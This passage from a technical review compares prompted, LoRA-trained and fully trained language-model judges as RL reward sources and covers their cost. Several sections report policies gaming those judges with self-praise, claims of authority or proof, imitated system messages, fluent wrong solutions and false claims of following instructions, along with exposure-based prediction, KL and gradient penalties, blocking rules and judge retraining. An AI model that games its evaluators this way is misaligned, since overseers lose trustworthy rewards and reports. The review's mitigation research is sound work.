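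This result supports training the judge, with two reservations. The gold score partly measures how well a policy deceives the gold judge, so the gain in real quality is unknown. The trained judge also learned its standard from the evaluator, while the untrained judge had only the written instructions. The comparison would be similar for a developer who trains a judge on human labels and has people evaluate the policy, but human labels are noisier and don't include 980 tokens of reasoning.

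It's also unclear how far the results apply to LoRA judges. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning the Qwen3 models and don't mention LoRA. Their learning rates, 0.00001 for imitation and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, are typical of updating all the weights. An adapter trained to output only a score would probably have the same weakness, since it would learn from the same labels and still score answers without reasoning first. An adapter trained to produce long reasoning seems more promising, but training it requires examples of reasoning.

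### A trained judge and GPT-4o as labellers

Yu and colleagues compared a trained judge with a stronger prompted one, though in offline training. Their policy, an internal model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A judge ran a knockout tournament among the answers, and the two best and two worst became preference pairs for DPO. The judge was GPT-4o in one version and their own trained 32-billion-parameter model in the other.

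On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general ability, the policy scored 7.20 before training, 7.40 after training on GPT-4o's choices and 7.60 with the trained judge. GPT-4o also graded the test. If it gives higher scores to policies trained on its own choices, the trained judge's advantage would be larger than these scores show.

The totals are odd, though, because each is lower than both of the paper's scores for its two parts, language and reasoning. Simply averaging the two parts gives 7.51, 7.82 and 7.88, which reduces the trained judge's lead from 0.20 to about 0.07. Without repeated runs, a difference that small could be chance. The result is still respectable for a 32B judge, but the judges are built on different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

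### LoRA reward models and ensembles

PERL uses LoRA to train scalar reward models with less compute. It does not show whether an adapter that writes verdicts is better than a prompt.

Because adapters are small, a developer can train several on one frozen model and use their disagreement as a warning. Uncertainty-penalised RLHF is based on this idea. A simple version of the reward is

$$r=\bar r-\lambda s$$

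where $\bar r$ is the average of the adapters' scores, $s$ their standard deviation and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose three adapters score one answer 6, 7 and 8 and another 3, 9 and 12. The second answer has the higher average, 8 against 7. With $\lambda=0.5$, its reward is about 5.7 and the first answer's is 6.5, so the policy learns to prefer the answer on which the adapters agree.

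For Qwen2.5-7B at rank 16, three adapters take up about 240 megabytes, while three full reward models would need roughly 45 gigabytes. But all three adapters depend on the same frozen weights and often on the same labels. If they all make the same scoring error, the penalty won't help. The Qwen judge and Galactica reranker that Shen and colleagues combined had more varied origins, and perhaps for that reason more varied errors.

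### Which judges have shared a training loop

A controlled comparison needs the same starting policy and training algorithm, with only the source of the reward changed. Across these studies and the ones by Agnihotri and Pandey and by Li and colleagues, the coverage is uneven:

| Rewards compared | Controlled runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge and few-shot judge | Agnihotri and Pandey | Few-shot ahead, but starting score unknown |
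| Few-shot judge and LoRA judge | Agnihotri and Pandey | LoRA ahead, with the same problem |
| Zero-shot judge and LoRA judge | Agnihotri and Pandey | LoRA ahead, with the same problem |
| Zero-shot judge and trained judge, probably without LoRA | Liu and colleagues | Trained judge ahead on gold scores, which the policies had partly gamed |
| Zero-shot judge and scalar reward model | Lee and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Judge ahead in summarisation, level on GSM8K |
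| Few-shot judge and small reward model | Kwon and colleagues | Judge ahead when examples were scarce |
| LoRA judges trained in different ways | Li and colleagues | EnGRICH ahead after 100 steps |
| LoRA judge and scalar reward model | None in these studies | – |
| LoRA judge and fully fine-tuned judge | None in these studies | – |

All three direct comparisons between the judges therefore rest on one study. Liu and colleagues' set-up could provide a second study with two additions: a Qwen3-4B judge with demonstrations taken from the gold judge's labels, and a LoRA adapter trained on the full set. The untrained and fully trained versions of that judge already exist. Human raters would have to evaluate the finished policies, because the gold judge is no longer reliable for this.

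## How policies exploit a judge, and what limits it

Some judges grade a policy's ordinary answers with 93% to 99% accuracy and still fail badly in training, because training rewards the answers a judge overrates until they become common. Developers can slow this process by restraining the policy, choosing a more robust judge or adding other checks alongside it, and all of these methods work with a prompted judge. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers requires an adapter, and there is very little evidence on how well such retraining works.

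### How a rare flaw becomes common

Suppose a policy writes one content-free answer in every thousand, and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of such answers. In a test on 1,000 of the policy's answers, this flaw causes 0.6 errors on average, so it will probably go unnoticed. But each accepted answer earns a reward, so training makes the policy write more of them. If nearly all its answers become content-free, the judge will be wrong about 60% of the time, even though its weights haven't changed.

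Some answers that exploit a judge contain only punctuation or an opening phrase. Others include claims of correctness, self-praise, repeated results or unnecessary formatting. In mathematics, they can also look like honest attempts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, using frozen zero-shot judges that received each problem and solution but not the correct answer. With a 3B Qwen judge, the 0.5B policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the wrong solutions that were accepted were fluent but had a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error, so a filter for strange text would miss them.

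Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, which could have misled a developer. In the four pairings Wang examined more closely, the policy had mostly just become less random. It more often gave the answer that was already its most likely one, and that answer was right about as often as before. Rewarding the 1.5B policy for correct answers, with the same settings, raised its held-out accuracy by 5 points, so the judge caused at least part of the lack of progress. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

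### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a rubric judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y,\mathcal{R})=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\mathcal{R}$ the rubric, and $r_{\text{true}}$ the answer's true quality. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, the systematic part of its error, which a policy can learn to exploit. $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while true quality stays flat or falls.

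A developer normally sees only the total reward. To observe its parts separately, the researchers deliberately added a bias in a test environment called CHERRL. One Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another checked whether the answer had a chosen feature, which earned the policy a bonus of 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either medical questions or instruction-following tasks, with one bonus feature per run.

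Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
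| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The policy tended to exploit such features sooner, perhaps because the genuine part of the reward was already reinforcing them. In the two runs without hacking, the policy probably wrote the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

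Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The true harm could be somewhat different, because the rest of the reward came from a language model with its own biases.

### Exposure

A bias can affect training only if the policy sometimes writes text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

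$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers with that pattern per step at the start of training.

Their runs used 256 answers a step. These figures come from two runs against the same small mathematics model as judge:

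| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | False positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Claim of proof without any working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Claim of proof without any working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For the claim of authority, the calculation is $256\times0.0213\times0.61=3.33$. In run A, the claim of proof fooled the judge more easily, but the policy exploited the claim of authority first because it wrote that claim more than three times as often. In run B, the policy imitated system messages more often than it claimed a proof, but it exploited the claim of proof first because the judge accepted that claim three times as often.

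Exploitation also begins sooner when exposure is higher. Lyu and colleagues estimated from earlier runs that it begins after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. For run A, this gives about step 82, with a predicted range of 44 to 153. Exploitation actually began at step 60.

#### The main runs

Lyu and colleagues ran their main experiment 36 times, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems against seven different judges. They tracked 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Some judges accepted answers that contained no mathematics, even though all of them could compare the policy's answer with the correct one.

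In all 12 runs where the policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest false positive rate would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and choosing the pattern the policy wrote most often would have been correct in only 2. Measuring exposure takes little compute. For each starting policy and set of problems, 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in one training run, were enough to estimate how often the policy wrote each pattern.

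All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on easy and hard problems, but the advantage GRPO gave an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems, where the judges accepted fewer of the other answers. Starting with easier problems might therefore delay exploitation, although the hard and easy sets also came from different mixes of sources.

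Fine-tuning apparently made one verifier better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting empty ones. The verifier, fine-tuned from a 1.5B DeepSeek model, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the content-free patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. This is only one pair of models, and it doesn't show whether a LoRA adapter would have the same effect.

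#### How far exposure can predict

The policy in these runs was small and almost never wrote the patterns naturally; only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy matched any of the 14 kinds. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns during a short round of fine-tuning, in about a quarter of the examples. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In six further runs, including A and B, only 3% to 3.8% of the examples contained patterns, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time.

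The 12 successful predictions in the main experiment came from only three starting policies. A larger policy might exploit a pattern outside the 14 known ones, and exposure can be calculated only for known patterns. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first.

### Restraining the policy

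A KL penalty works with any of the three kinds of judge because it changes the policy's training and not the judge. It didn't prevent reward hacking at any strength Liu and colleagues tried, but it helped considerably in another set of experiments.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judge. The judge scored each solution from 1 to 5 against the correct answer. Its prompt included one worked example, which makes it a minimal few-shot judge. With no restraint on the policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fill its answers with extra brackets and formatting tags.

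The researchers tested a KL penalty and an alternative called gradient regularisation, which changes the objective to

$$\max_{\phi}\;J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average reward for a policy with weights $\phi$, $\nabla_\phi J(\phi)$ is its gradient, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change in the weights makes a big difference to the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often depend on such fragile details, for example a wrong answer that scores well only with one particular layout. The penalty steers the policy towards answers whose reward is less sensitive to small changes. A KL penalty instead keeps the policy near its starting point, whether or not the judge is reliable there.

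To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and calculates the gradient again. In one set of runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

These are the policies' final GSM8K scores, with a comparison in which a program checked the answers:

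| Restraint on the policy | 0.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When trained on the judge's rewards without a KL penalty or gradient regularisation, the 1.5B policy almost stopped giving correct answers. The KL penalty prevented this and gradient regularisation worked better, but with either method the policy still did worse than when the program supplied the rewards. The KL penalty also lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 points when the program supplied the rewards, because it limited useful learning too.

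Much of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. The 0.5B model scored 3.0% on GSM8K here before training, but Alibaba measured 49.6% for it under a different test set-up. That is higher than the 41.0% it reached here after training with the judge and gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, and each result for the 1.5B policy comes from a single run.

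Gradient regularisation should work best against narrow tricks. It should help less if a judge favours all long answers, because that bias covers a wide range of text and a policy could exploit it without depending on fragile details. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even push a policy towards such a broad error, though they didn't see this happen.

### Using a stronger judge

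Using a larger judge from the same model family limits the policy's loss of accuracy, at least when the judges don't see the correct answer. In Wang's GSM8K runs, the 0.5B policy started at 33% accuracy. After 150 steps, it had fallen to 9% with a 1.5B Qwen judge and 25% with a 3B one. With a 7B judge it was still at 33%, no better than before training.

Wang also measured how much of each judge's resistance disappeared:

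$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

$\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the judge's false positive rate before training. The 7B Qwen judge's rate rose from 16% to 47%, which gives $h=0.37$, so it now accepted 37% of the kind of wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The value of $h$ was 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge. Model family therefore made a large difference even among judges of similar size.

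Lyu and colleagues' audit is another reason not to rely on a judge's size. A specialised 0.5B verifier accepted each of their 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of the content-free patterns on 85% of problems.

Developers can also use judges that reason before scoring. Liu and colleagues' results favour judges trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning, although the policies trained against these judges also learned to mislead the stronger model. With a prompted judge, the developer can turn on a built-in reasoning mode, but teaching the judge a particular way of reasoning takes an adapter or full fine-tuning. Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning, so those runs don't show how much reasoning would have helped.

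### Rules and known answers

A developer can run a program alongside the judge to reject known exploits. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked in each. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one, 10 steps later than in the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

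Broader rules are probably more useful. The problems had whole-number answers, so a rule requiring a number in the final answer box would have rejected all 14 patterns. But it wouldn't have caught Wang's fluent but wrong solutions, which also end in a number.

Checking solutions against known answers can reveal when a policy is exploiting its judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the same model as its judge. The reward was the log probability of the judge marking the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with rewards based on the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions turned into formulaic assurances and repeated final answers.

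Including the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in just 1% prevented the collapse with only a slight loss of accuracy. The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, which may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the reward falls by 6.8. Averaged over all prompts, that penalty is 0.07 when 1% include the correct answer, which is close to the gain from fooling the judge, and 0.68 when 10% do.

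Judges can't be fully trusted to use a correct answer they are given. Ackermann and colleagues' 1.5B judge was given the correct answer every time and still rewarded nonsense, as did several of Lyu and colleagues' judges. For questions where a program can compare the answers, it is safer to let the program supply the reward and use the judge only for the rest.

### Several judges at once

Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes, as Shen and colleagues' judge and reranker probably did. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the Qwen policy itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

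Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. They trained two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and an admission of ignorance 0.5. The developer has to make the judge fairly strict, or the policy never learns to admit ignorance.

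The 750 training questions included some about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama said it didn't know 98% of the former capitals it had previously got right, including ones that weren't in the training questions. When the researchers stopped it from saying that it didn't know, it still gave the right capital for 94% of them.

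A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. The KL penalty used in all these runs didn't prevent the problem either.

The policies' overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, so a developer would have to check results by topic to notice the damage. Very few labels can be enough to correct it. Using a more lenient grader, Yue and Vance changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 90% of the former capitals when the grader rejected all 12 and 5% when it accepted them.

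### Retraining the adapter

The developer can retrain a LoRA judge, like a stale reward model, on newly labelled answers from the current policy, especially high-scoring ones. With a prompted judge, the developer can only revise the rubric, replace some demonstrations or switch to another model. Those changes are quicker and may be enough to stop the judge from rewarding an obvious habit such as self-praise, but a few lines of text can't cover as many cases as a few thousand new labels.

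Ackermann and colleagues mention updating the reward during training but don't test it. The nearest evidence comes from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which Wang summarises. Li, Wu and Liu found short texts that flipped judges' verdicts, and a judge hardened against these texts no longer showed sudden rises in false acceptances during GRPO on mathematics. That result concerns short texts rather than fluent wrong solutions.

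Updating the judge is not enough without new labels. Rentschler and Roberts' judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed with every policy update, but it received no corrected judgments. It performed about as well as a frozen copy, and long training against it ended in collapse.

One round of retraining may not be enough, since policies switched to another pattern when Lyu and colleagues blocked the one being exploited. A developer could measure exposure again before each round and label more examples of the patterns that score highest. The labeled examples should also include ordinary good answers, or the judge may become too strict and develop new weaknesses. No published experiment seems to compare a LoRA judge retrained in this way with the same judge left frozen.

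## What developers report, and what judging costs

Developers' technical reports show that language models can work as judges in large training runs. Recent reports describe using a program to reward the answers it can check and a judge to reward many of the rest. The reports provide little evidence that one kind of judge trains a better policy than another, because developers rarely publish a second run in which only the judge differs. Cost is easier to compare, and it depends much more on how much the judge writes than on whether it has an adapter.

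### Rewards in recent releases

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI says it uses rules to reward reasoning and agentic tasks with checkable outcomes. For general tasks it uses "generative reward models", which grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of what the policy produces. Moonshot also uses these judges for coding and search agents, in addition to the checkable rewards. "Generative reward model" can mean a prompted or a trained judge, so readers can't tell from the term which of the three kinds Moonshot used.

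Moonshot wrote several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, partly to limit reward hacking. A trick that earns points under one rubric may earn fewer under another, unless it exploits a bias the judge has under all of them.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, uses a pairwise judge for tasks without a checkable answer. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference, and a program converts its score into a Bradley–Terry win rate. If the score is the answer's lead over the reference, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so the policy gains little from making a clearly winning answer look even better. Answers that beat the reference still get different rewards, which a plain win-or-loss reward would not allow, but the differences become tiny once the policy is far ahead.

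StepFun gives no reward to answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. This resembles the blocking rules that Lyu and colleagues tested, but covers a wider range of faults. For research reports written by an agent, a separate judge applies a rubric and returns a verdict of satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

StepFun also reports a controlled comparison of language-model verifiers for science and mathematics with a standard answer-matching program. In runs of 450 steps on an internal model, the verifiers beat the program by an average of 2.0%. The program may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. This result supports using a language model to check answers, but it provides little evidence about judging an essay. It also provides little evidence about whether to train the judge, since the runs did not compare kinds of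 judge.

### Olmo 3, an openly documented prompted judge

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI used judges only before reinforcement learning in its previous generation of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated answers to create preference data, and that the reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could verify. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from about the same time, used a scalar reward model for its online rewards.

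By the end of 2025, the institute was using a judge in its training loop. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a zero-shot judge built on Qwen3 32B, with reasoning mode off. The judge scores each chat answer from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference on some prompts and using only the prompt and answer on others. It takes up to 32,768 tokens of input and generates up to 2,048.

Chat prompts make up 20% of the 104,869 prompts for the reasoning models (Think) and 29% of the 171,950 prompts for the ordinary chat models (Instruct). A program can check responses to the other prompts against mathematical answers, code tests or precise instructions.

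AlpacaEval 2 is the closest test of what the judge was meant to improve. Another language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, and the score is a win rate adjusted for length:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

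Reinforcement learning lowered the score of both Instruct models, by almost 10 points for the larger one. The judge may not have caused the drop. The same stage raised the 32B model's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 23.3% to 57.9%, and such intensive training on mathematics may have made the model somewhat worse at conversation. Still, these results are poor evidence that a prompted judge improves chat. They are more consistent with a judge that limits the damage from other rewards.

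The Olmo researchers make a similar argument. When they trained a policy only on precise instructions, it got better at following them but scored worse on AlpacaEval. Training on the full mixture kept both scores high, and they credit the judge's rewards for keeping the chat answers well formed. But the mixture also added mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect. That would have required training on the same mixture without the judged prompts.

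The institute left out the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation or instability. This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' results, where a KL penalty kept one policy from collapsing. The results probably differ because most of Olmo's prompts had checkable rewards, which may have stabilised training much as known answers did for Shen and colleagues.

Olmo's algorithm also drops tied groups. Like Moonshot's algorithm for Kimi K2.5, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so noise in near-ties does less harm than it would under standard GRPO.

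### Kimi K2 and a judge updated during training

Moonshot's earlier model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), is a useful case for anyone considering retraining a judge. The policy's own model acts as the judge, which Moonshot calls a critic, and ranks its answers by comparing them in pairs. It first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, from public and in-house preference data, so it is trained as well as prompted.

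The judge uses three sets of rubrics: core rubrics that express the company's general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that human annotators write for particular instructions. The judge can weigh most of these criteria against its own preferences, so editing a rubric may change its verdicts less than a developer expects.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on the policy's latest answers to problems whose results a program can check. If the judge prefers a wrong solution, the program's result can be used to correct the judge. Moonshot hopes this will also make the judge better at judging essays and advice, which a program can't check.

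This deals with staleness better than a frozen judge, and at least some of the feedback comes from outside the judge, unlike in Rentschler and Roberts' runs, where the judge shared the policy's weights. The weak point is whether the training transfers from one kind of task to the other. Training a judge to spot algebra mistakes may make it stricter about confident claims in general, or may only improve how it judges algebra. Moonshot credits the whole framework with improvements in areas such as creative writing and understanding what users want, so the effect of the updates can't be separated from that of the rubrics or the checkable rewards. A run with the judge frozen halfway through would be much more informative about the updates.

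Moonshot also trained another judge to find unsupported factual claims, sentence by sentence, and added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The check suggests that false claims of success were a real concern, as they were in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

The reward sections of *Kimi K2*, *Kimi K2.5* and *Olmo 3* don't mention LoRA. This is only weak evidence against adapters, because a large developer has the compute to update all of a judge's weights. But it does leave adapters without a large-scale example like Olmo 3's prompted judge.

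### What one verdict costs

Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge has to read instructions, and it usually has to write something. Suppose that a question and answer take 600 tokens together, a rubric takes 400 and eight demonstrations take 4,000:

| Grader | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens left to read after caching | Tokens to write |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scalar reward model | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Zero-shot judge, expected score only | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
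| Zero-shot judge with a short rationale | 1,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Few-shot judge with a short rationale | 5,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Reasoning judge | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

A zero-shot judge that outputs only an expected score generates no text, so it uses about as much compute as a scalar reward model of the same size. Most of the extra compute a judge uses goes to generating the rationale or the reasoning.

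A model takes far longer to write a token than to read one. It can read a whole answer in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and the processor must fetch all the model's weights from memory for each one. At 2 terabytes per second, roughly the memory speed of an 80-gigabyte A100, fetching Qwen2.5-7B's 15 gigabytes of weights takes 7.5 milliseconds. A 1,000-token judgment therefore takes at least 7.5 seconds, while a score that needs only one pass takes a small fraction of a second.

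Servers work more efficiently by generating many judgments at once, so that each fetch from memory serves all of them. Memory usually remains the bottleneck. When the Olmo researchers measured their improved system on a node of eight A100s, generation used 43% of the available memory bandwidth but only 1% of the processors' arithmetic capacity.

How much a judge adds to the total compute also depends on the length of the policy's answers. In one Olmo 3 set-up, the policy generated an average of 14,628 tokens per answer. A judge of the same size that used its full 2,048 tokens would add 14% to the tokens generated for each judged answer, or about 3% overall if only a fifth of the answers went to the judge. For a customer-support policy that generates 200-token replies, a 1,000-token judgment would be five times as long as the reply.

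### Two training runs in GPU-hours

Liu and colleagues trained policies that answered without reasoning, in at most 2,048 tokens, while their judges could write up to 4,096. They used four nodes of eight A100s for the policy and another four for the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours:

$$2\times(4\times8)\times120=7{,}680\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

Half of the run's GPU-hours, 3,840, went to the judge's nodes. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the judge would cost about $7,700 per run.

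Training the judge took less compute. Each pass of supervised fine-tuning needed about 80 GPU-hours, and reasoning judges did best after two or three passes. Each 100 steps of reinforcement learning added 640 GPU-hours, and the best judges appeared after 100 to 200 steps. The total is roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the compute the stronger model used to label the data. For a developer who uses the judge in several runs, hosting it will take more compute than training it. Shorter reasoning would save a lot of compute, but Liu and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge reasoned briefly.

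The load in Agnihotri and Pandey's three-way study is much harder to believe. They describe 300,000 PPO steps with 128 answers each, which makes 38.4 million judgments. With a 3,000-token few-shot prompt, the judge would have to process

$$38{,}400{,}000\times3{,}000\approx115\ \text{billion}$$

prompt tokens before caching. A 7B model performs about 15 billion arithmetic operations per token, so an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need around 3,900 hours to read them. If caching covered 2,500 of the 3,000 tokens, this would fall to about 650 hours. The judge's replies would come on top.

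Reading the prompts is therefore feasible, but 300,000 steps is suspiciously high. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the policy would have answered each one more than 5,000 times. Even at ten seconds per step, the run would have lasted 35 days. The 300,000 may count answers instead of steps. If so, the few-shot judge read only 0.9 billion prompt tokens, and a developer who budgets from the study's description would overestimate that figure by a factor of 128.

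Paying another company for each judgment avoids hosting a judge, but the bill grows with every answer. A loop that grades 1,024 answers at each of 1,200 steps needs about 1.23 million judgments. At the $0.06 that Lee and colleagues estimated for a GPT-4 label in 2023, these would cost about $74,000. Prices vary widely between models and over time, so it helps to multiply the current price by the planned number of answers before choosing a judge. The provider may also change or withdraw the model, which would change the reward mid-project.

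### Several adapters on one base model

A developer may want separate LoRA judges for accuracy, safety and tone. Each rank-16 adapter takes up about 81 megabytes, so ten judges sharing one copy of Qwen2.5-7B would need only about 16 gigabytes for their weights.

This works because the server can keep the adapter's correction separate from the original weights. For an input $h$, each adapted matrix computes

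$$W'h=Wh+\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ah)$$

The first term, $Wh$, uses the same weights for every judge, so the server can calculate it for a mixed batch of requests in one operation. The server then adds the correction from each request's adapter. At this rank, the adapters add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic, though the many small operations can slow the server by more than that.

The policy can share the base model too, if the developer also trains it with LoRA. The server then uses one adapter for the policy and another for the judge. With both adapters switched off, the base model serves as the reference model for the KL penalty and as a zero-shot judge. Sharing could let a run fit on one processor instead of several. However, the policy and the judge also share the base model's blind spots, so the developer should have people or a model from another family grade the finished policy.

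A prompt cached with one adapter can't be reused with another, because each adapter changes the keys and values the model computes for the same text. Three LoRA judges with the same 4,000-token prompt would therefore need three caches of about 230 megabytes each, nearly three times the memory of the adapters.
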